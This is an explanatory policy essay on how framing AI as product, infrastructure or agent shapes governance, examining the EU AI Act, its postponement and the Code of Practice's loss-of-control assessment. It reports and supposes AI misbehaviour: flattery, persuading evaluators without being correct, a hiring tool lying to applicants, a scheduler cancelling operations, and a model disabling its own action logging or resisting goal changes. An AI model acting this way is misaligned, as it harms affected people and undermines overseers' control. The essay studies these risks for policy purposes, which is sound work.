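# How Government Classifications of AI as Product, Infrastructure or Agent Affect Which Risks Are Governed

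## What a policy classification of AI is and how it selects risks

A policy classification of AI is a government's view of what kind of thing AI is. Officials may treat AI as a product, which a company makes and must make safe before selling it. They may treat it as infrastructure, a shared base of chips, electricity, data centres and models that a country builds and protects. Some have recently begun to treat it as an agent, which pursues goals and acts with little human direction. The classification matters because each one brings its own laws, budgets and officials. A risk that those officials don't usually handle can end up with no one responsible for it, even when everyone involved knows about it.

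The word "AI" alone gives little indication of which risks a law covers. American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills dealt with subjects as different as faked videos, biased decision software and rogue AI systems, but journalists called them all AI legislation.

### Framing

The theory of how descriptions select problems comes largely from the study of news. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) tried to unify the many loose uses of the term. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them salient, meaning easier to notice, understand and remember. In a complete frame, the writer defines a problem, identifies its cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example was American reporting during the Cold War. Reporters identified foreign civil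 wars as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors, and treated American support for the other side as the natural remedy.

The same four parts appear in AI policy. A minister who thinks of AI as a product sees defective goods as the problem and a careless maker as the cause, blames the maker, and proposes testing before sale. A minister who thinks of AI as infrastructure is more likely to see the problem as scarce computing power or dependence on foreign suppliers, and the remedy as building more infrastructure. This second view can be entirely true and still give the minister no particular reason to check whether models are doing things that nobody intended, which can happen even in a data centre that is secure, well powered and domestically owned.

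Entman gave as much weight to what a frame omits as to what it includes, because readers who are never shown an alternative remedy seldom think of one themselves. He also cautioned that frames exist in the writer, the text, the reader and the surrounding culture, and that finding one in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Wording can have a large effect. In an experiment he cites, 72 per cent of people chose a disease programme when they read about the lives it would save, and 22 per cent chose the identical programme when they read about the deaths. Yet readers with settled convictions may ignore the wording. A close reading of a national strategy can therefore establish what its drafters made prominent, but experiments are needed to show how the wording affects readers.

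### Metaphors, strategies and legal definitions

Talk of "framing AI" conflates a metaphor in a speech, the organising description of a strategy and a definition in a statute. A politician who compares AI to electricity can persuade an audience but binds no one. When a government organises a strategy around a description, it allocates money and staff accordingly, and some ministry takes the lead while others drop out. A legal definition determines who owes what to whom, whether or not anyone finds it persuasive.

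The fullest survey of analogies for AI is *AI is Like…*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. It traces how metaphors influence five stages of policymaking: what engineers and investors pursue, which effects scholars study, which of those effects reach the political agenda, which policy tools look suitable, and how legislators and judges treat the result. It then lists 55 analogies, from "brain" and "black box" to "the new electricity", and the concerns each one raises. Calling AI a product draws policymakers' attention to procurement and product safety rules. Calling it a generally enabling technology draws their attention to its spread across sectors and to who gains and loses. Calling it an agent raises questions about incentives, harmful interactions among many agents, and power slowly moving away from people.

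For over a decade the American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. According to the review *AI is Like…*, this description enlarged the military's role in cybersecurity and helped bring about US Cyber Command. The case is some evidence that a description can shape policy, but the influence may have run the other way, because officers who wanted a larger role in cybersecurity had good reason to prefer a word that gave them one. Much the same doubt applies to any claim that a description of AI caused a government to attend to some risks and neglect others.

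Even a clear legal definition can miss its purpose, a problem the review calls "governance misspecification". Lawmakers write a rule about an artefact as a proxy for what they care about, and the artefact later stops being a good proxy. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" using thresholds that took too little account of how fast computers improve. The Outer Space Treaty restricted nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry them through space without technically placing them in orbit.

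### Product, infrastructure and agent as ideal types

Product, infrastructure and agent work best as ideal types, sociology's term for deliberately simplified models meant for comparison with more complicated real cases. A single piece of software can fit all three of these categories.

The product view treats AI as separate items, each with a maker, an intended purpose and a point, usually the sale, by which it should be safe. This view appeals to regulators because they have long experience with machinery, toys and medical devices. *AI is Like…* records two weaknesses. Product rules may miss risks that arise during development, and they deal poorly with effects on fundamental rights that don't look like consumer harm. The first weakness matters a good deal for misalignment, because a model that a company trains and uses only internally has no buyer, so on a strict product view there may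 be nothing yet to inspect.

Governments that treat AI as infrastructure focus on the systems that everyone shares. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) gives an academic version of this position. It argues that once finance, computing, organisations and public expectations all depend on the same AI systems, assessing safety, accuracy, fairness and compliance is too narrow. Governments also need to ask about dependency, concentration, lock-in, resilience and whether a substitute exists. The paper therefore distinguishes the risk of AI as infrastructure for a whole regime from the risk of an AI system. That distinction seems right, and it also means that an official can watch supplier concentration closely without learning how a given model behaves.

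The agent view focuses on what an AI system does. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) define AI agents as systems that can independently take actions in pursuit of complex goals with limited human oversight. They first describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, proposed to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer, and lost money over the month. A later version with better models and a second AI agent acting as "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The problem arose from a long series of decisions that other people could influence, rather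 than from a single defective output, and would have been hard to detect in an inspection before sale.

Real policy documents mix the types. The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, takes its system of checks from product safety legislation, but its definition of an AI system mentions autonomy and adaptation after deployment, which are traits of an agent, so most AI agents fall within it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out, however, that most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and being an agent does not by itself make a system high-risk. They also argue that the drafters tacitly assumed systems with clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and a tidy division of roles among the companies involved. Those assumptions fit conventional software reasonably well, but they are much less accurate for a system that plans and adapts as it runs.

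### Misalignment, loss of control and systemic risk

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a somewhat wider definition that includes conflict with the norms of a community or society. It describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored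 it and went to the old place.

Loss of control, which is much more serious, means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment makes this more likely, but either can occur without the other. A chatbot that flatters its users against its developers' wishes is misaligned, but its developers can still switch it off. Somebody could also deliberately instruct an obedient system to undermine human control.

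Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The last condition depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. This division is useful for policy because a developer can test capabilities and propensities before release, but the bank or power company that installs the system often controls its permissions. A law that places duties only on developers therefore imposes no duty on the people who control part of the risk.

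The Safety Report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It separates this from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them. An official who thinks of AI as infrastructure might well notice the passive kind, since it resembles dependency, and miss the active kind. Experts disagree sharply about how likely the active kind is. Some consider even human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

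*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the concept itself, observing that writers on loss of control often never define control. It proposes defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control through mere disruption, without any AI gaining it, and systems far short of superintelligence can cause this. The definition is broad, perhaps too broad to distinguish the catastrophic cases that the Safety Report warns about. The criticism still matters for policy, because if a government promises to guard against loss of control without specifying whose control, or over what, an inspector would struggle to tell whether anyone had kept the promise.

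"Systemic risk" has two meanings. In ordinary use, and roughly in the Safety Report, it means harm that spreads through a society or economy as people adopt AI widely. The report's examples are disruption of the labour market and the weakening of human autonomy. In the AI Act, the term is narrower and applies to the most capable general-purpose models. A risk can therefore be systemic in one sense but not the other. The Safety Report classifies loss of control under "malfunctions", separately from systemic risks, but a model that escaped control could present a systemic risk under the Act. Slow job losses from thousands of ordinary applications are a systemic risk in the wider sense but may well fall outside the Act's definition.

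### Five questions, and the difference between naming a risk and governing it

To get from a description of AI to its effect on risk, one has to find the duties. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI laws by the harm at stake, the design of the intervention and the actor it targets, anywhere from chip manufacturers to end users. A slightly finer set of questions suits the comparison of governments:

1. What unit do the rules regulate: an application, a model, a data centre, a company?
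2. Who carries the duty?
3. What event triggers it?
4. Which harms count?
5. Which body checks?

The choice of unit constrains most of the other answers. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) call this unit the "regulatory target" and distinguish it from the objective, the outcome lawmakers want. They argue that general-purpose AI makes a poor target. A hiring tool and a credit-scoring tool both help to make decisions about people, so lawmakers can write common rules on discrimination and explanation for them. People use a general-purpose model to screen applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, and these uses raise different concerns. Their common features are technical, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Rules based on such features tend to be "broad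 in scope, but shallow in substance".

They advise regulating uses and consequences instead, because technical rules invite evasion. Their example is European law on genetically modified crops. Lawmakers targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may carry equal or greater risks.

This argument is persuasive for harms tied to a particular use, but less so for loss of control, where the danger would come from a model's capabilities and tendencies, whatever it is used for. Wang and colleagues allow for such cases by accepting technical criteria as a last resort if rules on uses are impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and if the benefits exceed the harms. Whether loss of control meets these conditions depends largely on whether it is plausible, which experts dispute.

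An AI assistant that schedules a hospital's appointments and operating theatres could be classified as a product, infrastructure or an agent, and each classification draws attention to different risks. As a product, it is software with a manufacturer and a stated purpose. The manufacturer has to show before sale that it doesn't, for example, push urgent patients down the list, and a product safety authority checks. As infrastructure, it matters because half the hospitals in the country run it on one company's model and one company's servers. The duty then probably falls on the operator, an outage triggers it, and the relevant harm is a week without surgery. As an agent, it can message patients, cancel bookings and reassign staff, under an instruction to keep the theatres full. It could learn to cancel complicated operations because they overrun, even if the manufacturer's tests found no fault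 and the servers never went down. To catch this, somebody would need a duty to limit the assistant's permissions, monitor it over weeks and stop it, and neither the product nor the infrastructure classification leads naturally to that duty.

A hospital regulator might well mention such behaviour in a report without giving anyone a duty to address it, which would make it a named risk. A governed risk is one for which an identifiable actor has a duty, with a stated trigger and a body that checks compliance. Some existing tools for grading policy draw part of this distinction. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores how a policy deals with societal risks on four steps: no consideration, a mention without detail, some guidelines, and clear guidelines and requirements. That scale is sensible for assessing the range of risks a policy covers, but the test for a governed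 risk is stricter in one respect, because a clear requirement that no authority checks would not pass it. Research funding doesn't pass either, because a grant to study loss of control doesn't oblige any developer to prevent it.

A law can also cover a risk it never names. An authority with power to order the repair of any dangerous malfunction may catch a misaligned system, for example, so counting mentions of "misalignment" is a poor way to measure coverage. A risk that is governed may still be governed poorly. The value of a duty to test a general-purpose model before release depends on the tests, and Wang and colleagues doubt that tests of a model on its own can reliably predict how it will perform once people have adapted it and put it to work.

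## The EU AI Act's rules for AI systems: AI as a product

The longest part of the European Union's AI Act treats AI systems much as older EU laws treat lifts, toys and medical devices. A company has to show that its system is safe enough before selling it, and national inspectors can make the company repair or withdraw it afterwards. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst describe this product safety procedure as the core of the Act and say that lawmakers later added other material, including separate rules for general-purpose models. The risks this core covers depend mostly on what the company sells the system for, and they will count as governed once the core's duties apply.

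### The New Legislative Framework

The New Legislative Framework is the EU's standard method for product safety, which it set out in 2008 and extended in 2019. Lawmakers write broad "essential requirements" for a type of product, and standards organisations work out the technical detail. Before selling the product, the manufacturer needs a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product and the company's safety procedures meet the requirements. The manufacturer can sometimes do this check itself but otherwise must bring in an independent body. After the assessment, the manufacturer attaches the CE mark and may sell the product in every member state. National "market surveillance authorities" watch for dangerous products and can order a recall.

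This method serves trade as well as safety. Under Article 1, the AI Act aims to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst therefore warn American readers against seeing the Act as an example of European caution. Its drafters assumed that makers know their products best and that officials should mostly step in when something goes wrong. Under European medicines law, by contrast, a public authority examines a drug before anyone may sell it.

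The Act sorts AI systems by use. Article 5 bans a few practices, such as social scoring and most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work. Systems for "high-risk" uses are legal but must go through the product safety procedure. Most other systems are subject to few requirements.

### A hiring tool under the Act

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads applications for warehouse jobs and ranks the applicants. In the Act's terms, the company is the provider and the employer that uses the tool is the deployer.

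The company first defines the tool's **intended purpose**, the use the provider intends and describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation (Article 3(12)). This determines whether the tool is high-risk. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of eight areas that includes education, policing and critical infrastructure. Recruitment falls under point 4. The European Commission can add uses under Article 7, but only within those eight areas and only if they are at least as risky as the uses already listed. A system that behaves dangerously in an unlisted use therefore stays outside the high-risk rules, unless it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

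Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt its system from the high-risk category if, for instance, the system performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. No official reviews this decision in advance. Kaminski and Selbst worry that the exception will encourage companies to add a human to the process for show. The company in the example probably can't use it, because the exception never covers systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their expected performance looks very much like profiling. A provider that uses the exception must record its reasons and register the system. Proposals to revise the Act would have abolished the registration requirement, but lawmakers kept it in a shorter form.

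Article 9 requires **risk management**. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the tool poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use it as intended. It must also estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, test the tool, and reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. Article 10 requires training data that suits the people the tool will rank, and Article 15 requires the tool to be appropriately accurate and robust.

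These articles can cover some misalignment, although they don't use the word. For example, the company might have trained the tool to predict which workers would stay for two years, and the tool might have learned to mark down applicants who had taken parental leave. The developers would have caused this unintentionally by using length of stay as an imperfect stand-in for being a good worker. The provider would have a duty to look for the problem because it harms a fundamental right in a listed use. Lawmakers have since listed "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, but they did so in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation and creates no duty.

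The rules on **human oversight** divide the work between the provider and the employer. Under Article 14, the provider designs the tool so that people can supervise it, and explains in the instructions how much supervision it needs. Under Article 26, the employer must follow those instructions, assign competent people with enough authority, keep logs, monitor the tool, and stop using it after a serious incident. The employer must also tell applicants that the tool plays a part in decisions about them.

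The weakness is that a provider who has never seen the employer's recruitment office decides how much oversight the tool needs there. In an earlier paper on the draft Act, Rebecca Crootof, Kaminski and Nicholson Price concluded that "nobody is really responsible for the human-machine system as a whole". If the employer connects the tool to the company's email and lets it reject people directly, the danger depends on a choice the provider can only try to anticipate. Article 27 requires public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, but it does not require this of an ordinary warehouse company.

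The provider of a hiring tool carries out its own **conformity assessment** (Article 43(2)). It confirms that its quality management meets Article 17, that its documents show compliance with the requirements, and that it has a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device follows the procedure in medical device law, which usually involves an outside body. European scholars and activists have criticised the difference, arguing that it shows less concern for rights than for physical safety. Kaminski and Selbst find it even more surprising that providers of AI for critical infrastructure may also assess themselves. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools and most other listed uses, according to its *Article 43* page.

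In practice, the company will look for a technical standard to follow. Under Article 40, authorities presume that a system complies if it meets a harmonised standard, one that a European standards organisation wrote at the Commission's request. Critics object that private bodies will end up deciding what a fundamental right requires. The objection has some merit, but the process is not entirely private. The Commission can reject an inadequate standard and write its own specification, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public must have access to them.

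The company can now attach the **CE mark** (Article 48) and **place the tool on the market**, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. It must collect data on how the tool performs throughout the tool's life (Article 72). Under Article 20, it must fix, disable, withdraw or recall the tool if it learns that the tool no longer complies, and inform the authorities if the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights. The authorities can also investigate and order a withdrawal (Article 79). Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

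A rejected applicant has much weaker powers. She can complain to the market surveillance authority (Article 85) and ask for an explanation of the decision (Article 86), but the Act gives her no right to sue the provider. Courts will have to decide how far the right to an explanation goes. A court in Sofia has asked the Court of Justice whether Article 86 lets a judge demand the source code used to generate telephone bills automatically.

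Finally, the company will want to update the tool. A **substantial modification** is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the tool's compliance or its intended purpose (Article 3(23)), and it requires a new conformity assessment. The German technology association VDE explains that changes the provider determined and documented in advance are exempt. These rules work well for software that its maker updates twice a year. It is less clear how they apply when the tool's behaviour drifts without anyone changing it, perhaps because it keeps notes on earlier applicants and relies on them more and more.

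### The postponed deadlines

As of December 2026, the company has none of these high-risk duties. They were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier EU lawmakers adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses in Annex III. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

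The European Union gave practical reasons for the delay. The standards and guidance were late, several countries had been slow to set up their authorities, and companies would have faced much higher costs without these in place. Lawmakers did not change their view of what kind of thing AI is, and the Act still classifies the hiring tool as a high-risk product, as it did before the Omnibus. But for those sixteen months, the provider has no high-risk duty to look for the parental-leave problem. Classification alone is therefore not enough to predict coverage, because the same classification can carry a binding duty or a postponed one, depending on whether the institutions are ready.

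The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. Under the revised Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. A company that lawfully sells a single copy in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies without meeting the requirements. Systems for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives providers some reason to release a system early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it safer. But companies revise AI software often, so many may lose the exemption fairly soon.

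The Omnibus also lightened some duties. The Commission will publish a voluntary template for monitoring after sale instead of a compulsory one. AI in machinery moves from the Act's main procedure to machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. An AI component that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

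### Kaminski and Selbst on the product core and its additions

Kaminski and Selbst argue that lawmakers could have treated an AI system as part of a bureaucratic process instead of a product. A hiring decision, for instance, involves a company's policy, a recruiter with a quota and a deadline, and the software. Because lawmakers began with the software, the Act places the main duties on its maker. If they had begun with the process, they would probably have placed more duties on the employer and given the applicant more rights.

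Treating AI as a product brought the assumptions of product safety into the Act. Product regulators expect some harm and try to keep it at a tolerable level, whereas European courts usually ask whether someone has violated a right, however small the measurable damage. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both are hard to quantify for harms such as discrimination. The choice of enforcer also matters, because different agencies will probably notice different problems in the same hiring tool. Early national plans gave a leading role to the transport and communications agency in Finland and to the cybersecurity agency in Italy, while Luxembourg and Malta turned to their data protection authorities.

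Kaminski and Selbst call the result a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and vague requirements within, which standards bodies and the Commission must fill in. They also show how much of the Act came from outside product regulation. The Commission proposed the product rules in 2021, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. When data protection regulators complained that the draft ignored the people AI systems affect, lawmakers added the right to an explanation and the rights assessment for some deployers. Kaminski and Selbst trace most of the bans to news stories, such as those about Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from photographs it collected online.

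Their account supports a modest version of the claim that classification determines which risks are governed. Classifying AI as a product settled the default duties and who would enforce them, but lawmakers still added rules for risks that fitted the classification badly, once those risks had become prominent enough or had influential advocates.

### Risks that the product rules handle poorly

Much of the procedure assumes that a system will do roughly what its maker sells it to do. Article 9 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the warehouse tool to choose managers. The article is harder to apply when the tool does something nobody asked for. Suppose a later version can write to applicants and learns to tell weaker ones that the job is no longer available, because this raises the average quality of those who remain. Tests of how consistently the tool ranks people would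 not detect this behavior.

An authority could still act once somebody noticed the problem. Under Article 82, it can demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. This power is valuable because it covers misaligned behaviour that no one had thought to name. But it depends on somebody being able to withdraw the system, which would no longer be easy after a loss of control.

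One of the newest parts of the Act shows that lawmakers can regulate an AI system's behaviour without relying on its intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not sell systems built to produce such images, or systems for which the images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the design if the company lacks adequate safeguards. Lawmakers could in principle write a similar rule about AI systems that deceive their operators or resist being switched off. But they would need to describe the behaviour precisely, and misaligned behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances might not count as reproducible.

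The Act's rules are also difficult to apply to general-purpose chatbots. An employer can paste a hundred CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best ten, even though the chatbot's maker may never have intended it for recruitment. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of a provider. This fairly clearly covers an employer who retrains the system for hiring, but it is much less clear whether it covers one who only types a request. The Omnibus obliges the original provider to help the new one with documents, known failure modes and technical access. However, the original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specifies that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and one sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do so.

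The Act covers more internal use than critics of product law sometimes suggest. Its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use" (Springlex, 2024, an online edition of the Act), so a software company that ranks job applicants with its own tool is covered even if it never sells the tool. But an AI developer that uses an unreleased system to write code and run experiments may be exempt, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Lawyers could argue about when daily internal use stops being development and becomes service. Even if it counts as service, the high-risk rules would usually not apply, because AI research is not one of the eight areas in Annex III.

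Harm can also build up across many systems that are each acceptable alone. If most warehouses in a region use similar hiring tools, every employer may reject an applicant whom one tool ranks low, even though each provider has kept its own error rate down. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but no provider has to measure the combined effect of all the hiring tools on the labour market, and it would lack the data to do so.

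### Leicht's objection to the product view

In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Leicht compares this last problem to the spread of smartphones. If phones and social media did damage teenagers' mental health, as many people believe, the damage came from their combined spread, not from the release of any one device or app. A regulator who inspected each product before sale would have found little to object to.

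Leicht also objects that product regulators usually ask whether a given harm is acceptable, without giving a company credit for benefits in another field. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor for children can also make it a good tutor for criminals, and a developer can't easily prevent the bad use without harming the good one. Leicht expects that as AI reaches more fields, each interest group will demand rules against the harm it knows best, until the rules together prevent much of the good that AI could do. A second objection is that product law divides responsibility between the maker and the user, but an agent that serves many people at once, or follows vague instructions, may do things that neither of them chose.

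Leicht thinks product rules do little about the gravest risks. A developer in a desperate race may break them and accept the consequences, and a developer may lose control of a model it uses only internally. Leicht would rather regulate what goes into AI: the companies that develop it, who controls the computing power, data and models, and the work of aligning and controlling the systems. Leicht openly accepts that some preventable scams, job losses and crimes will happen as a result.

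The argument about autonomy is weaker against the AI Act than against liability law, Leicht's main example. In a lawsuit, a court has to trace the harm back to somebody's fault or product. Under the Act, the provider's duties begin before any harm occurs. The provider must test, monitor and correct the system and keep records, however independently the system behaves. If the hiring tool starts lying to applicants, an inspector can order the company to stop it without first deciding whether the company or the employer caused the lie. Having a clear responsible party is a considerable advantage, and it becomes more useful as systems grow harder to predict.

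Product law is also enforceable, because authorities can obtain documents and training data, impose fines and order recalls. The Omnibus strengthened these powers for AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises these systems, and it can now inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. A government that regulated developers directly, as Leicht prefers, would need most of the same powers.

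The case for tested standards is weaker. The EU has used the method on physical products for many years, but the standards for AI were so late that they delayed the law. Nobody yet knows whether a standards committee can specify adequate human oversight of an AI agent as reliably as it can specify the brakes of a lift. Leicht also predicted that product rules would provoke a backlash and politicians would then cut them back. The Omnibus partly fits that prediction, but lawmakers postponed the main duties instead of repealing them, and they added new bans in the same law.

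The high-risk rules do not adequately address Leicht's remaining point, about internal use. Requiring every hiring tool to pass a stricter assessment would not help. The law would have to impose duties on developers based on what their models can do, which is closer to the approach EU lawmakers took when they added rules for general-purpose models.

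## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models: how loss of control entered a product law

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no special rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT. The draft classified AI by the purpose it was sold for, but a model that can write poems, contracts and computer code has no single purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, during the negotiations, and lawmakers responded over the following year by adding separate rules for such models. They first called them "foundation models" or "frontier models", then settled on "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many systems. Carey (2025) writes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that new applications like ChatGPT nearly derailed the Act. The added rules require some developers to assess whether people could lose control of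 their models.

### From a system's purpose to a model's capabilities

In the Act's terms, a model is the trained mathematical core that turns an input into text, images or actions. A system is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window, a memory and connections to other software. The hiring tool is a system, and its provider's duties depend on its intended purpose. The new rules regulate the model itself, and the provider's duties depend on what the model can do, whatever customers later use it for.

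Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Article 53). Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, and these are the ones that relate to loss of control.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's wide reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale among the companies that build on the model and their customers. Carey compares this with finance, where systemic risk refers to a cascade of failures among interdependent banks. Lawmakers widened the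 term to include harm that a model does to society, which is much harder to measure than a bank's exposure to other banks.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models (Article 3(64)), so the category moves as the technology does. Lawmakers also wanted a test that a company could apply early. Under Article 51(2), the Commission presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This is a total for the whole of training and has nothing to do with the computer's speed. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from), and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to

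6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25,

which is just over the line. Carey cites an estimate of about 25 such models in 2025.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it (Article 52(1)), and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It does so using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, its training data, its kinds of input and output, and whether it has at least 10,000 business users in the EU. The Commission must also consider the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. These last criteria describe an agent, although the law otherwise treats AI mostly as a product.

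Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks as the Act defines them, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. *Recital 114*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows that lawmakers wanted providers to evaluate models especially before first placing them on the market.

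Article 55 creates a duty for providers but does not mention misalignment by name. The closest wording is in a recital, which can name a risk but does not itself create a duty. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention, and also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital is good evidence that the Article 55 duty covers loss of control. The Commission takes this view in its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, which includes loss of control among the large-scale harms that providers must address.

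### The Code of Practice

The Act does not explain how to assess such a risk. Lawmakers left that to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission with contributions from over a thousand interested parties, including the companies that develop the models. The Code appeared in July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk as the Act defines it.

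Article 55 binds every provider of such a model, but the Code is voluntary. A company can comply by signing and following the Code, or in another way that satisfies the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still applied to Meta, but the AI Office had no agreed standard for judging Meta's compliance.

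Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents and harm to democratic processes as examples.

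The Code's drafters define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible sources they list include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. This definition is wider than the one in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the Code does not require the loss to be irreversible. They prefer to distinguish three degrees: a "deviation" that people can contain easily, a "bounded" loss of control that they can contain at great cost, and a "strict" loss of control that is permanent and ends in human extinction. The Code's wider definition seems more practical for a regulator, since a company can study small, recoverable failures and learn from them.

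ALLAI explains that signatories follow the Code's procedure at each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. A company that wants to release a model that can operate a computer unsupervised for several days would first identify the risks by considering the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). These correspond closely to the Safety Report's three conditions for loss of control. The company might ask, for example, whether the model would switch off the software that records its actions if the recording slowed it down.

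To analyse the risk, the company then tests whether the model can find and disable the recording and how often it does so without instructions, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be in real use. It compares the result with the criteria for acceptable risk in its Safety and Security Framework, a document that every signatory has to write, apply and keep up to date. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it, perhaps by retraining the model or moving the recording somewhere the model can't reach, and then assess it again. It repeats this process until every identified risk is acceptable. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

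Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code's second draft, which asked companies to state the conditions under which they would stop developing or deploying a model. That is a real commitment, but the law contains no figure for a tolerable chance of losing control. Raman and colleagues also caution that estimates for rare and novel catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. An inspector could therefore show fairly easily that a company had skipped a step, but would find it much harder to show that the company had set its threshold in the wrong place.

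### Carey's objections to systemic risk as a legal concept

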